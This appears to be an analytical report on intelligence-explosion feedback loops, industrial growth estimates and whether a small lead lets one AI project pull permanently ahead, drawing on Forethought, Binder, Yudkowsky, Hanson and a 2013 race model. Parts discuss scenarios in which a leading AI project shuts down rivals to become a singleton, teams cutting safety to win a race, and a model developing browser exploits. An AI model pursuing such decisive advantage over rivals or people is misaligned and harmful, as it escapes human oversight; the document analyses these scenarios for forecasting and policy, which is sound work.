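Forethought's analysis of the three types of intelligence explosion, by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, starts from three feedback loops, each with a delay in every round. The authors stress that their estimates are very rough.

| Loop | What AI has to take over | Delay in each round | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible gain in effective computing power |
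|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | about 3 months to train a new model | 50% | a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | research and design at chip companies and their suppliers | many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | a millionfold |
| Chip production | all the labour of building and running chip factories | years to build a factory | 80% | 100,000-fold on Earth |

The chances are for each loop alone and exclude obstacles such as regulation and war. The chance rises to 75% with software and chip technology together, and to 90% with all three loops.

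The slower loops are more likely to accelerate because their returns seem to be better. Forethought estimates that each doubling of research on computer hardware has produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar. Thorstad's semiconductor figures give a similar result. The eighteen-fold fall in research productivity implies that effort grew about eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, or just over four doublings. Chips doubled about 21 times, or about five times per doubling of effort, which is several times what a self-accelerating loop needs. But researchers also had more equipment each year, so Forethought lowers its estimate for a loop in which only the thinking grows.

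The argument about chip production hardly depends on new ideas. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chip factories, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and MacAskill, argues that the case for self-improvement is therefore stronger for physical industry than for software.

An intelligence explosion could happen even if better software alone failed to produce one. More and better chips would let companies run more AI researchers and more experiments, which could also revive progress in software.

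It would be slower, though, because a better chip design is of little use until factories have made many of the chips. At the recent pace of growth, making as many AI chips as already exist takes about a year. If the new chips are twice as good, six months of production would double the world's computing power for AI, and if they are four times as good, three months would. But the first batch also takes about five months to make, package and test, so the doubling would take eleven months in the first case and eight in the second, even if the design took no time.

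Forethought expects AI to shorten the delays, because companies will automate the quickest parts of the process first and the resulting progress can then speed up the rest. In its "rapid" scenario, a large software explosion lasting months leads to technology that makes chip production much quicker from the start. In the "gradual" scenario, software and chip technology are not enough, and progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 before the production loop speeds it up. The "bumpy" scenario falls between these two: software improves about a thousandfold, then slows down until the hardware loops take over.

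The build-out gives some support to the idea that AI could shorten the delays. A very capable AI could have planned TSMC's Arizona project better and shown inexperienced workers how to install the machines. But it could not have issued the permits, and turbine makers would still have had to decide whether to risk building more capacity.

### How fast robots could build more robots

Industry might also grow explosively. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar argue that AI would first direct human workers, for example by using cameras and microphones to advise them as they work. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Further growth would require robots, and they use two methods to estimate how long a fully automated economy would take to double its stock of robots and other machines.

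In 2022 American manufacturing added value equal to about 48% of the value of its buildings and equipment. At that rate, it would take about two years to reproduce them. This estimate ignores the cost of human labour, but Davidson and Hadshar expect continuous operation to make up for that. They think better management by AI could cut the time by a factor of two to four, and their final estimate is a year or less.

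The other estimate begins with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year. It would pay for itself in five months. But that price is based on spreading the cost of the factory over many years. If the manufacturer had to pay for a new factory within one year instead of ten, each robot's share of the cost would be about ten times as large. Building quickly also costs more. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, but saving the cost of human planners and designers brings it back to about one year.

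Davidson and Hadshar call the piece a rough research note, and it gives inconsistent estimates for the first doubling, something like a year in the main text and a few years at the end of the appendix. For comparison, the world's stock of industrial robots last doubled in six years, and popular products such as solar panels and smartphones have doubled about every two years. Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up as production becomes cheaper. If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings would take just under five years in total, although, as with Chalmers's speed explosion, a minimum construction time would prevent this.

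Neither method shows whether industry makes the right things to reproduce itself. American factories produce a lot of food and medicine, for example, which can't be used to build a steelworks. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, addresses this with government tables that record what each industry buys from the others. He assumes that robots and computers replace all workers, then calculates which mix of industries would grow fastest if it reinvested everything. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he concludes that such an economy would double about once a year without any new technology. The present economy takes about fifteen years to double, according to Hanson's *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*.

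The robots' cost makes little difference because a $30,000 robot working around the clock would replace enough labour to pay for itself in about six weeks. The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, finds that output could grow at a rate of 0.79 a year, doubling every 10½ months, if factories ran as intensively as they could in a national emergency.

Construction delays lower this rate. In a simplified version of the calculation, machines that start work today come from resources the economy committed L years ago, when it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). The growth rate g is therefore given by

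g = 0.79 × e^(−gL).

Builders commit resources gradually, so L is about half the construction time. The table assumes that everything in the economy takes the same time to build.

| Construction time | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| None | 10½ months |
| Six months | 12 months |
| Two years | 17 months |
| Four years | 22 months |
| Eight years | 31 months |

Long delays slow growth less than their length suggests, because work on new factories starts before the previous ones are finished. But someone has to start enough projects years in advance, confident that demand will keep doubling. The caution of turbine makers suggests that private companies may not do this without guaranteed orders.

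These figures are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates how long today's American economy would take to reach that mix while people keep consuming as much as they do now. Output of machinery and metals could double within months, because present production is small compared with what rapid growth would need. Electricity is the slowest of the important sectors. With construction delays and realistic levels of saving, its output takes four to five years to double, though the second doubling takes about half as long. This matters for AI too, because data centres need a great deal of electricity.

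### Objections to the estimates

The most relevant objection for AI is about chips. One commenter on *Part 1* had expected advanced chip production to be the main obstacle to doubling the economy every year. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital such an economy needs, and that a sector with long lead times can make up for them by expanding earlier. The commenter doubted that more spending could expand such a complex industry quickly enough, and suggested that the problem might appear at the fourth doubling instead of the first. Another commenter asked whether the problem might be limited to the most advanced chips, which need EUV machines.

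A product that accounts for a small share of costs can still limit production if nothing can replace it. Binder's tables group all semiconductors together, so they cannot show the effect of one company making all the EUV machines. An economy that ran short of advanced chips could probably run its robots on simpler ones and keep growing. The shortage would slow AI research more, because it depends heavily on the best chips.

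Some jobs may also resist automation. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy. Binder assumes that people can retrain for the remaining tasks quickly enough, which would be difficult if those tasks required a lot of skill, as installing chipmaking equipment does.

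Natural resources look like a smaller problem. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive metals would not slow growth much. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. With solar panels, batteries and nuclear power instead of fossil fuels, Binder expects each doubling to take closer to two years than one.

People might also not want such rapid growth. One commenter asked who would buy a car every other day. Another answered that governments and companies competing for power would always have a use for more factories. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting only half its output would still double every 20 months. He expects regulation to slow growth, but not to stop it everywhere. A person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), an interview with Binder, thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion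 is possible but gave very little indication of how likely it is. This criticism is fair, because the tables show what industry could produce if its owners chose to expand as fast as possible, and whether they will depends on politics and commerce.

### When factories set the pace

If software alone is enough for an intelligence explosion, manufacturing hardly affects its speed. An explosion that lasted a year would end before a chip factory started on the first day could produce anything. Factories would still determine how quickly the resulting AI could build robots, laboratories or weapons.

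If software stalls, as in Forethought's bumpy scenario, further progress depends on more and better chips. The world's computing power for AI takes about three years and four months to grow tenfold if it doubles every year, and more than six and a half years if it doubles every two.

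## Whether a small lead becomes permanent

A project that has to wait for chips, factories or test results gives its rivals time to catch up. The early authors discussed this mostly by contrasting two kinds of takeoff, their word for the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence. In a local takeoff, one project outgrows the rest of the world. In a global takeoff, AI systems everywhere improve at about the same time and no single project gets far ahead.

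### Yudkowsky's two extremes

A feedback loop produces a lasting leader only if improvements stay with whoever made them. Yudkowsky asks why the country that knows most doesn't move further and further ahead, if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge. When he wrote, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year, compared with 3% for Australia's, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. Early humans did leave chimpanzees further and further behind, and he points out that chimpanzees had no way of acquiring human genes.

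In his most local scenario, a few projects keep their research secret, and their AIs are so different that none can use another's improvements. One project finds a basic algorithm that nobody else has. Towards the end, its AI makes a large jump in ability, for example when it understands proteins well enough to build nanotechnology. A rival that was seven days behind is now so much weaker that the leader can shut it down or restrict its growth, and the result is a singleton.

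In Yudkowsky's most global scenario, many projects have similar AIs and trade improvements freely. An AI gains more by selling a discovery to thousands of others than by keeping it, just as Stephen King gains more by selling his novels than by keeping them to himself. No project solves 90% of the protein problem before another has solved 88%. Yudkowsky does not present this outcome as safe, because human brains cannot download new algorithms, and AIs might therefore leave people behind even if they kept pace with one another.

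Yudkowsky leans towards the local scenario, mainly because he expects large returns on reinvested thought. He illustrates this with a case he finds implausible, in which someone discovers a trick that produces superintelligence five seconds later. No rival would find the trick in that time, and the discoverer would have no reason to sell it.

The example also shows how limits on research affect secrecy. A project that can exploit a discovery in seconds will keep it secret, but one that needs years of work and billions of dollars' worth of chips has to earn money in the meantime. AI companies do this largely by selling access to their models, and rivals can learn from those models.

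### Hanson's objections

Hanson thought a global takeoff was much more likely. In the 2008 debate he argued that new information technologies usually start in many incompatible versions and that the versions which make sharing easy tend to win, so an AI project that could use other people's improvements would outgrow one that had to find everything for itself. Yudkowsky later wrote that this argument and the progress of open-source chess programs had shifted his view significantly, and that he now found a global takeoff "not completely unthinkable".

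Hanson was largely right that competing designs would be winnowed. Nearly all language models now use the transformer architecture, though companies keep many of their later improvements secret.

Yudkowsky also attributes a broader argument to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed the description. In this argument, the first human-level AIs would be a small part of an economy of more than seven billion people. Most progress in AI would therefore come from that wider economy, and no single AI could contribute more than a tiny fraction of the progress. As AIs became cheaper, they would do more of the work, and the world economy would gradually speed up until its doubling time was between a month and a year.

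In the debate, Hanson also warned against treating the arrival of a new technology as a total war that only one side can survive. People who see it that way have little reason to cooperate, so they may bring about the conflict they fear.

In his comment on Muehlhauser and Salamon's survey, published in *Singularity Hypotheses* in 2012, he questioned whether their concerns are really about AI. He argued that the concerns follow from accelerating change in general, which increases conflict between generations because people live to see descendants with unfamiliar values gain power. This conflict could also arise in a global takeoff with no permanent leader.

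Loosemore and Goertzel doubted that one secret project could outpace the rest. They expected governments to compete fiercely once an explosion seemed possible, and thought whole national economies might serve the goal of getting there "before the other side does". They also thought that an AI was more likely to double its intelligence in two months rather than five years if it used open-source software and ordinary hardware. Rivals could easily copy such an AI, so in this example the conditions that favor a fast explosion also shorten the lead.

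Muehlhauser and Salamon write of initial advantages that compound, but compounding alone does not increase a leader's relative lead. If two projects both improve by 10% a month, one that starts 20% ahead stays 20% ahead. Its relative lead grows only if it improves faster than its rival, either because a project's growth rate rises as it improves or because the leader has something the rival lacks.

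### The race model of 2013

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how competition affects safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

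A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. The simplest case is one where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team also takes an extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when

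s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster if µ = 2 and e = 1, along with the results for better-informed teams.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. (There is an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then take big risks, and the winner among many teams is seldom weak.)

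More information can also increase the danger. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team takes only the precautions that its lead allows. With µ = 2, the best team's average lead over the second is 0.67 when there are two teams but only 0.33 when there are five, so the winner of a five-team race tends to take fewer precautions. In a related footnote, Yudkowsky writes that a careful project might require its AI to prove that each change to itself preserves its goals, which would delay the project relative to less restrained competitors.

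Armstrong and colleagues assume the winner's permanent advantage rather than derive it. They assume that the first AI will be very powerful and that reaching it first brings a large advantage. Their model stops when one team wins, and the other teams never finish their own AIs, so it cannot show how long the winner would stay ahead.

This assumption also affects the results on safety. If a losing team could build a similar AI six months later and recover most of what it had lost, a rival's success would hurt it less, which corresponds to a lower e in the model. For five teams that know nobody's capability, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. So people who overestimate how permanent a lead would be may take more risks to get one. But teams that finished later could also cause disasters, which the model does not include.

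### How much a seven-day lead is worth

Suppose two projects follow the same path and their abilities double every D days. If one is L days ahead, it is

2^(L/D)

times as capable as the other. "Ability" here can mean anything that grows in this way, such as the amount of research an AI can do in a day.

| Time for ability to double | 7-day lead | 3-month lead | 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 128 times | about 10²⁷ times | about 10⁵⁵ times |
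| One week | 2 times | 8,192 times | 67 million times |
| One month | 1.17 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| Six months | 1.03 times | 1.41 times | 2 times |
| Two years | 1.01 times | 1.09 times | 1.19 times |

(Growth could not really continue at one doubling a day for three months, so the largest figures have no practical meaning.)

Yudkowsky's seven-day lead produces a wide gap only in the top row. If ability doubles every six months, the same lead makes a project only about 3% more capable than its rival, which is too little to take over the world. To become 100 times as capable, the project needs a lead of about 6.6 doublings. That lead is about a week if ability doubles every day, but more than three years if it doubles every six months.

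An explosion can be very fast by ordinary standards and still leave a seven-day lead small. Davidson defines a software explosion as progress equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year, or roughly one doubling every 22 days. At that rate, a seven-day lead is equivalent to 1.25 times as much training compute.

The table also shows that Hanson's position depends more on shared knowledge than on slow growth. He thought the world economy might eventually double every month. If one project grew at that pace and no knowledge leaked out, a rival six months behind would be 64 times weaker.

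A delay that nobody can shorten limits how much a lead is worth. Suppose that training each new generation of AI takes three months. For a seven-day lead to be worth a factor of 128 in capability on average, each generation would have to be about 10²⁷ times as capable as the last. But progress would come in steps. If each generation is ten times as capable as the last, the leader is ten times as capable as its rival for one week in every thirteen and level with it for the other twelve. The leader would have to do something decisive during that one week.

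### Acceleration, copying and thresholds

The formula assumes a constant doubling time. If instead the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, as in one of the earlier examples of a software explosion, infinitely many doublings would in theory fit into about 101 days. A leader that stays exactly seven days ahead would be only 1.14 times as capable as its rival near the start. It would be nearly 4 times as capable a week before the end of the 101 days, 57 times as capable a day before, and about 21,000 times as capable an hour before.

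This is the best mathematical case for Yudkowsky's scenario, because a small lead that hardly matters for months suddenly becomes enormous. But this depends on the doubling time shrinking to days and then hours. If testing or training made every doubling take at least a week, the advantage would never exceed a factor of two.

The formula also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice, employees change jobs, researchers publish papers, and customers can see what a product does. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a more capable one, which is called distillation. Yudkowsky imagined that AIs with very different designs might be unable to trade improvements and would find it easier to learn from a large dataset. Distillation does both, because the dataset consists of another AI's answers.

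A rival who stole the leader's AI could gain more than one who imitated it. A trained model is a set of files, so a spy who copied them would have the leader's entire AI workforce as of that day, though the rival would still need chips to run it. A theft that took a week to organise would help a rival a great deal at one doubling every six months, but rather less at one doubling a day.

Some abilities matter mainly above a threshold. For an attacker, a model that is almost good enough to break into a browser is much less useful than one that is just good enough. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It developed the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome, though they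 thought a stronger model or better prompting might succeed.

Thresholds can therefore make a small lead either decisive or useless. GLM 5.3 was several months behind the best models in cybersecurity but could still attack a browser with more than 200 million users. A leader with much better AI is not safe from such a rival unless it uses that AI to improve its defences.

A lead is not permanent, however large the ratio becomes, as long as the follower can keep going. A project seven days behind will reach the leader's present level in seven days. To stay ahead, the leader must stop its rivals or keep improving faster than they do forever. Yudkowsky's scenario includes an attack on rivals, but not an estimate of how long it would take. An attack on another project's computers might take hours, while anything that required new laboratories or factories would take much longer, and the leader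 might no longer be far ahead by then.

### Gaps between developers in 2026

The best available evidence on imitation comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

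The lag grows by one day for every day without a better release, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. The lag at release did not widen steadily across these three models. Followers have repeatedly come within a few months of the leaders, which is closer to Yudkowsky's global scenario than to his local one.

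Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in 2026 on its own index of general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The measured lag also depends on whether a test's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* reports four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes a model look better than it is.

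Kimi is almost at the front on some measures. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on another index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. The gap is hard to use in a formula because it is three months on one index and nearly nothing on another.

The gaps among the leading companies are small too. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index at 169, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points higher than the October leaders. Open-weight models were eight points behind the leaders when their average lag was four months, so a five-point gap may correspond to about ten weeks. This conversion is very rough, and Bogaart and colleagues call Fable's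 score just one data point.

All these figures compare models that the public can use. The actual gap also depends on how long each company keeps its models private. Moonshot offered Kimi to paying customers on 23 October, twelve days before it released the weights, so the lag was 52 days at that point and 64 days when the weights came out. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners about two weeks before releasing it to the public. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a leader held back its best model for four months and a follower released its own within two weeks, the actual gap would be about three and a half months longer than the public one.

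### When a bottleneck protects the leader

Bottlenecks can shorten a lead by slowing the leader down, but they can also prolong it if the leader has most of the scarce input. For example, a rival that worked out the leader's algorithms on its own would still be short of chips if the leader held most of them.

If the elasticity of substitution σ between researchers and computing power is below 1, research output has a ceiling proportional to computing power, no matter how many researchers are added. A developer with seven times as many chips as its rival therefore has a ceiling seven times as high, and the rival can't make up the difference by adding researchers. Even if σ is 1 or more, the extra AI researchers that might make up for missing chips need chips to run on.

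According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. They also report that the computing power added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total grows at the same rate, a developer that could not add to its present chips would lose 60% of its share within a year.

An advantage in chips can make a lead grow, which the simple formula does not allow for. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and improves twice as fast as its rival. It will be nine months ahead after one year and fifteen months ahead after two. At equal speeds, the lead would stay at three months.

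Yudkowsky thought local and global takeoff might be closely enough balanced for policy to decide between them, for example by giving a well-intentioned project more money, computing power or talent than its nearest competitor. He added in a footnote that if hardware matters more than the quality of researchers, it becomes more important which projects have the most computing power.

Governments have since begun to influence this directly. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also describes new licence requirements for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned operations there. The US Commerce Department's export-control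 bureau, BIS (2026), said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If each new model still arrived 64 days behind the leader and the lag then grew until the next release, the average lag would be about five months with releases every six months and about eight months with yearly releases. The true effect could be larger, because a company with less computing power might also produce weaker models.

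Another Chinese company, Z.ai, has missed its planned November release of a model with about three trillion parameters. One of the newspaper's sources attributed this partly to safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced against distillation, and said the chip rule could delay the model into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes pressure from both the American government and American AI companies. The safeguards and the chip rule reinforce each other because distillation saves computing power.

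Z.ai has found at least a partial way around the chip shortage. In late November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. Davidson expects good researchers to make this kind of substitution. If the design works as well as Z.ai says, it can make up for some of the company's missing chips, though American companies could use similar designs with their larger supply.

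Real-world data can also protect a lead. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), companies with closed models may be able to improve them by training directly on user feedback. A company with more customers would get more feedback, build a better model and attract still more customers. Open-weight developers often can't collect this feedback, because other people run their models. Revenue has a similar effect, since it pays for more chips.

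However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share these advantages, since all three have large supplies of chips and many users. Chip controls might help them stay ahead of Moonshot for years without helping any of them get ahead of the other two. That would give the United States and some of its companies a lasting advantage, but a singleton would need a further step, such as a merger, a government takeover or one company pulling away from the others.

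### Leads when AIs do the research

Once AIs do all the research, a lag of the same number of days could mean a much larger difference in efficiency, so today's gaps do not show what will happen then. By one of the estimates described earlier, AI software has become about three times as efficient each year. At that pace, Kimi's lag of 93 days means the leader's software is 1.3 times as efficient. If AI progressed as fast as in Davidson's software explosion, the same lag would make it about 19 times as efficient, provided that the follower could not copy anything during those 93 days.

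A company that fell behind during an intelligence explosion could probably copy less from the leader than it can now. The leader might stop selling access to its best model and use the chips for research instead, and rivals could then no longer train on that model's answers. Ideas would also spread less through people, because AIs doing the research don't change employers or discuss their work at conferences. The few people who still understood the work would be easier to monitor.

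A leader can keep its models to itself only if it can do without the revenue from selling them. That may be possible for a few months, which would be enough for a fast software explosion. If the explosion needed new data centres and chip factories, the leader would have to pay for them for years, and investors might not wait that long for a product.

Automation would also help followers. AIs could search published work for clues about a rival's methods, work out how its products were built, or break into its computers. A follower that had fully automated its research would no longer need scarce human experts to catch up.

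How far apart the leading companies end up depends heavily on how tightly chips limit research. If AI researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips, growth could accelerate, and even a gap of about ten weeks between Anthropic and its nearest competitor could become a very large advantage. If they can't, three companies with broadly similar chip supplies would probably stay fairly close, while those with far fewer chips fell further behind.
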